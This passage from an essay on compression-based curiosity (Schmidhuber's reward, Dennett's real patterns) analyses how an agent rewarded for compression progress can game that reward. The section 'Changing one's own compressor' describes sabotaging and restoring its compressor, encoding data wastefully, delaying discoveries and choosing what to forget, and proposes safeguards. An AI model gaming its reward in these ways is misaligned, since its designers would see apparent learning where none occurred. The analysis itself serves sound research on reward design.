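Dennett's criterion still depends on the choice of language. He considers a sender who gives each picture a name, such as F. He replies that the names must belong to a system that can describe every possible picture, so some names have to be 900 bits long. This rules out naming as a general method of compression, but it doesn't rule out U_bad, which can describe every string and still has a one-bit name for one particular string. Every string therefore contains a real pattern unless the language is fixed, and someone has to choose which language to fix.

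Even with a fixed language, many patterns in the same data meet the criterion. The philosopher McAllister raises the related question of how scientists can tell whether a pattern is evidence of a phenomenon in the world. Betting on new data helps, since bets based on a pattern that fits old data by accident will soon lose money.

### Changing one's own compressor

An agent scored by its own compressor may be able to raise its score by first making the compressor worse. Suppose it has stored a 1,000-bit string of repeated blocks in 120 bits. It switches off its ability to notice repeats, so the string takes 1,000 bits again. It then switches that ability back on, and the return to 120 bits may count as an improvement.

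This earns nothing under Schmidhuber's formula, just like forgetting and relearning a key. But his 2008 paper describes the reward in words as a signal the agent receives whenever it learns to save bits, and doesn't mention a penalty for losing them. A programmer who implemented only the rewards would build an agent that could earn 880 points any number of times.

The usual safeguard is to test the old and new compressors on the same history, as in the version of the reward in Looks. This stops an agent from being rewarded just because its latest data were easier to compress. It doesn't stop sabotage, because the history grows between switching off and switching on.

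Suppose a second string of repeated blocks arrives while the ability is off. The agent lost 880 bits on the first string when it switched the ability off. Switching it on again shortens the two strings from a combined 2,000 bits to 240, a gain of 1,760, so the agent ends up 880 bits ahead although it has learned nothing.

| Rule for the reward | No tampering | Off and on, no new data | Off and on, one new string |
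|---|---|---|---|
| Count gains only | 0 | 880 | 1,760 |
| Count gains and losses on the same history | 0 | 0 | 880 |
| Count gains over the best compressor so far | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are new calculations, and so is the general result behind them. When both compressors are tested on the same history and the agent starts with no data, the lifetime reward is

(bits that each observation added on arrival, summed) − (bits for the whole history at the end).

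An agent can increase this total by encoding new data inefficiently and improving the encoding later. The first encoding can even be longer than a literal copy. If the agent stored every incoming bit a thousand times and then deleted the extra copies, it could add almost a thousand bits to the total for each bit observed. The revealed-key device adds only about one.

The rule in the last row of the table prevents this. The agent keeps copies of all its earlier compressors and gets a reward only when a new one encodes the present history in fewer bits than any of them. It gets no reward for switching an ability off and on again, because an old copy already had that ability.

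Applying the rule takes a lot of computing time, however. Schmidhuber estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory data at about 100,000 bits per second, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits in total. Running one old compressor over that history at a gigabyte per second would take more than ten hours.

The rule also doesn't stop an agent from learning late on purpose. In the earlier instrument example, a perfect law shortens each 32-bit reading by 22 bits. If we ignore the length of the law, an agent that adopts it after 1,000 readings earns 22,000 bits, while one that waits for 10,000 earns 220,000. No earlier compressor contained the law, so adopting it late looks like a genuine discovery. Valuing later rewards less would limit the delay but not remove it. If rewards lost one per cent of their value with each reading, the agent would do best to wait for about 100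 readings.

Schmidhuber's design offers some protection, because the part of the agent that chooses actions does not edit the compressor directly, but it does choose what data the compressor receives. The agent could avoid observations that would reveal a law until it had collected enough other data for the law to compress. If the compressor was a neural network that forgot old skills, the agent could also look at other data until the network had forgotten a pattern, and then return to it. Schaul and colleagues accept that a forgotten pattern becomes interesting again. That seems right for a person rereading a novel after twenty years, but an agent that could choose what to forget could keep finding the same data interesting and never seek anything new.
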